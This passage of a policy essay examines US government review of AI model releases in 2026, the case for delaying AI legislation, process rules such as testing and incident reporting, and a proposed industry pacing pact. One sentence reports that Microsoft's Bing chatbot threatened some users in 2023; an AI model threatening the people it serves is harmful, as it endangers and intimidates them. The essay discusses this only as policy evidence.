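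The legal basis is also uncertain, because the government did not publish the directive. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department most likely used a 2018 export law. That law lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for anything that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had regularly sent such letters about computer chips bound for particular customers in China, but had never used one so broadly. The law also exempts these decisions from the usual public consultation and much of the usual court review, which helps explain how quickly the directive was issued.

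Without those safeguards, outsiders could not tell a security decision from a political one. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Some people suspected that the directive continued that dispute. Nobody has shown that it did, but the government's secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

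On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is therefore voluntary "in name only". The think tank, which opposes the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that any president could use the same power to favour an ally, for example by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election.

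Companies also knew little about the rules. Officials finished the framework around the start of August but kept it secret. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the framework appears to be seven pages long, and that the government refused to release any of it to a group that had sued for it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen it, while open-source developers were mostly left out. Even before that, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry missed Biden-style regulation. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic got its models back partly by making commitments about future releases, and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic broke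 them.

A government can act this quickly under settled law. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the US aviation regulator grounded similar aircraft the next day. The public order applied to every American airline that flew them and required an inspection before each one could fly again. An airline could have challenged the order in court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a comparable power over AI models, with a time limit, compulsory disclosure and review by judges. Anthropic, too, said in June that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

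### The case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) applies the financial concept of a real option to lawmaking. A company considering a factory can build it now or wait until it knows more about demand. The option to wait is worth money because the company cannot easily recover the cost of a factory it should not have built. Rinehart argues that a legislature has a similar option, and that if it passes a bad law now, it loses the chance to pass a better one later.

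An example with invented figures shows when this works. Suppose a testing rule is equally likely to be good, benefiting society by $10 million a year, or bad, costing it $8 million a year. Legislators are planning for ten years, and after one year they may learn which kind of rule it is.

| Choice | Expected benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pass a rule now that nobody can repeal | $10 million |
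| Wait a year, then pass the rule only if it is good | $45 million |
| Pass it now for one year, then renew it only if it is good | $46 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then pass a permanent rule | $9 million |

Waiting is much better than passing a permanent rule if legislators learn something in the meantime. But a rule with an expiry date works just as well as waiting, because most of the advantage comes from being able to drop a bad rule. Waiting would look worse if a disaster could happen during the year without a rule.

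Rinehart replies that the United States already has protections while it waits. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law and the power to recall products. He accepts that companies find uncertainty costly, and suggests this is why some lobby for federal rules. On the worst risks, he writes that "detection is more important than prevention", which is a good argument for laws that require companies to test their models and report the results.

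Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators would drop a bad rule. Once a statute is in force, companies build their business around it, and some people earn a living from compliance. A rule can also spread. They cite a California flammability rule for furniture that became in effect a national standard and filled homes with flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic. They think legislators could avoid this with expiry dates and reviews, but probably won't, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

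California's furniture rule lasted far too long, from 1975 until the state replaced it in 2013. Avoiding statutes would not have prevented this, because the rule belonged to a state agency, which could have changed it without asking the legislature. Companies that made the chemicals had also campaigned to keep it. A compulsory review every few years might have prevented the delay.

### Does waiting produce the evidence?

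The case for waiting assumes that legislators will know more next year. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that they may not, because AI companies produce much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court, so some evidence is never recorded.

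Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how the developer works. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information.

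They list 15 measures of this kind, including frontier model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one, a government AI institute. Another measure would let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which would make it easier to apply Judge Hand's reasoning about the tugboats to AI.

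By this definition, a duty to red-team a model and publish the results is a process rule, while a ban on releasing a model that falls short of a pass mark is a substantive rule. Someone who thinks the science is too young to set a pass mark can therefore still support compulsory testing.

Casper and colleagues also compare demands for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics in the 1960s. This comparison is less convincing because tobacco companies denied harms that their own scientists had found, whereas AI researchers genuinely disagree about many of the risks.

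Process rules can be wasteful too. Dickinson and Frazier cite America's environmental impact statements, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although government auditors found little information on their benefits. They warn that a government that requires reports without hiring people who can evaluate them gets only "the appearance of oversight". This serious objection applies to every disclosure law discussed so far. But $2 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and the leading companies already do much of the testing.

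Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to make disclosure less burdensome. A company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later. It could report less urgent matters at regular intervals, which would also avoid rushed assessments just before a release. Governments could combine reports without naming the companies, so that a developer that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them. The law would also need to set a minimum standard for risk assessments, because if companies had to report only what their own assessments revealed, the easiest way to comply would be to assess very little.

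Companies may fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how democratic lawmaking is supposed to work.

### Slowing the technology instead

The remaining way to narrow the gap is to slow the technology down. On 4 September 2026, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the legislators behind the three state AI laws, responded to the Hugging Face break-in by calling on the leading developers to negotiate a pact. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they want a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that independent outsiders would verify. They said the pact should not replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

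A pact would address the problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause alone, which was that less careful companies might take the lead. It could also take effect sooner than a law. But any company could refuse to join, and a pact among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Agreements among competitors to limit what they produce can also violate American antitrust law, so the companies might need an exemption from Congress before they would sign.

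The companies would also have to agree on what to slow down. Outsiders could check a limit on the size of training runs fairly easily, but better training methods would gradually weaken it. A limit on dangerous abilities would be closer to what legislators want, but it would depend on tests that researchers still dispute.

Even a successful pact would help some lawmakers more than others. In the earlier example of a testing rule that slowly goes out of date, halving the pace of change would lengthen the best interval between revisions from about 17 months to two years. A well-staffed agency could probably keep to that schedule, but a legislature that returns to a subject once a decade would still be far behind.
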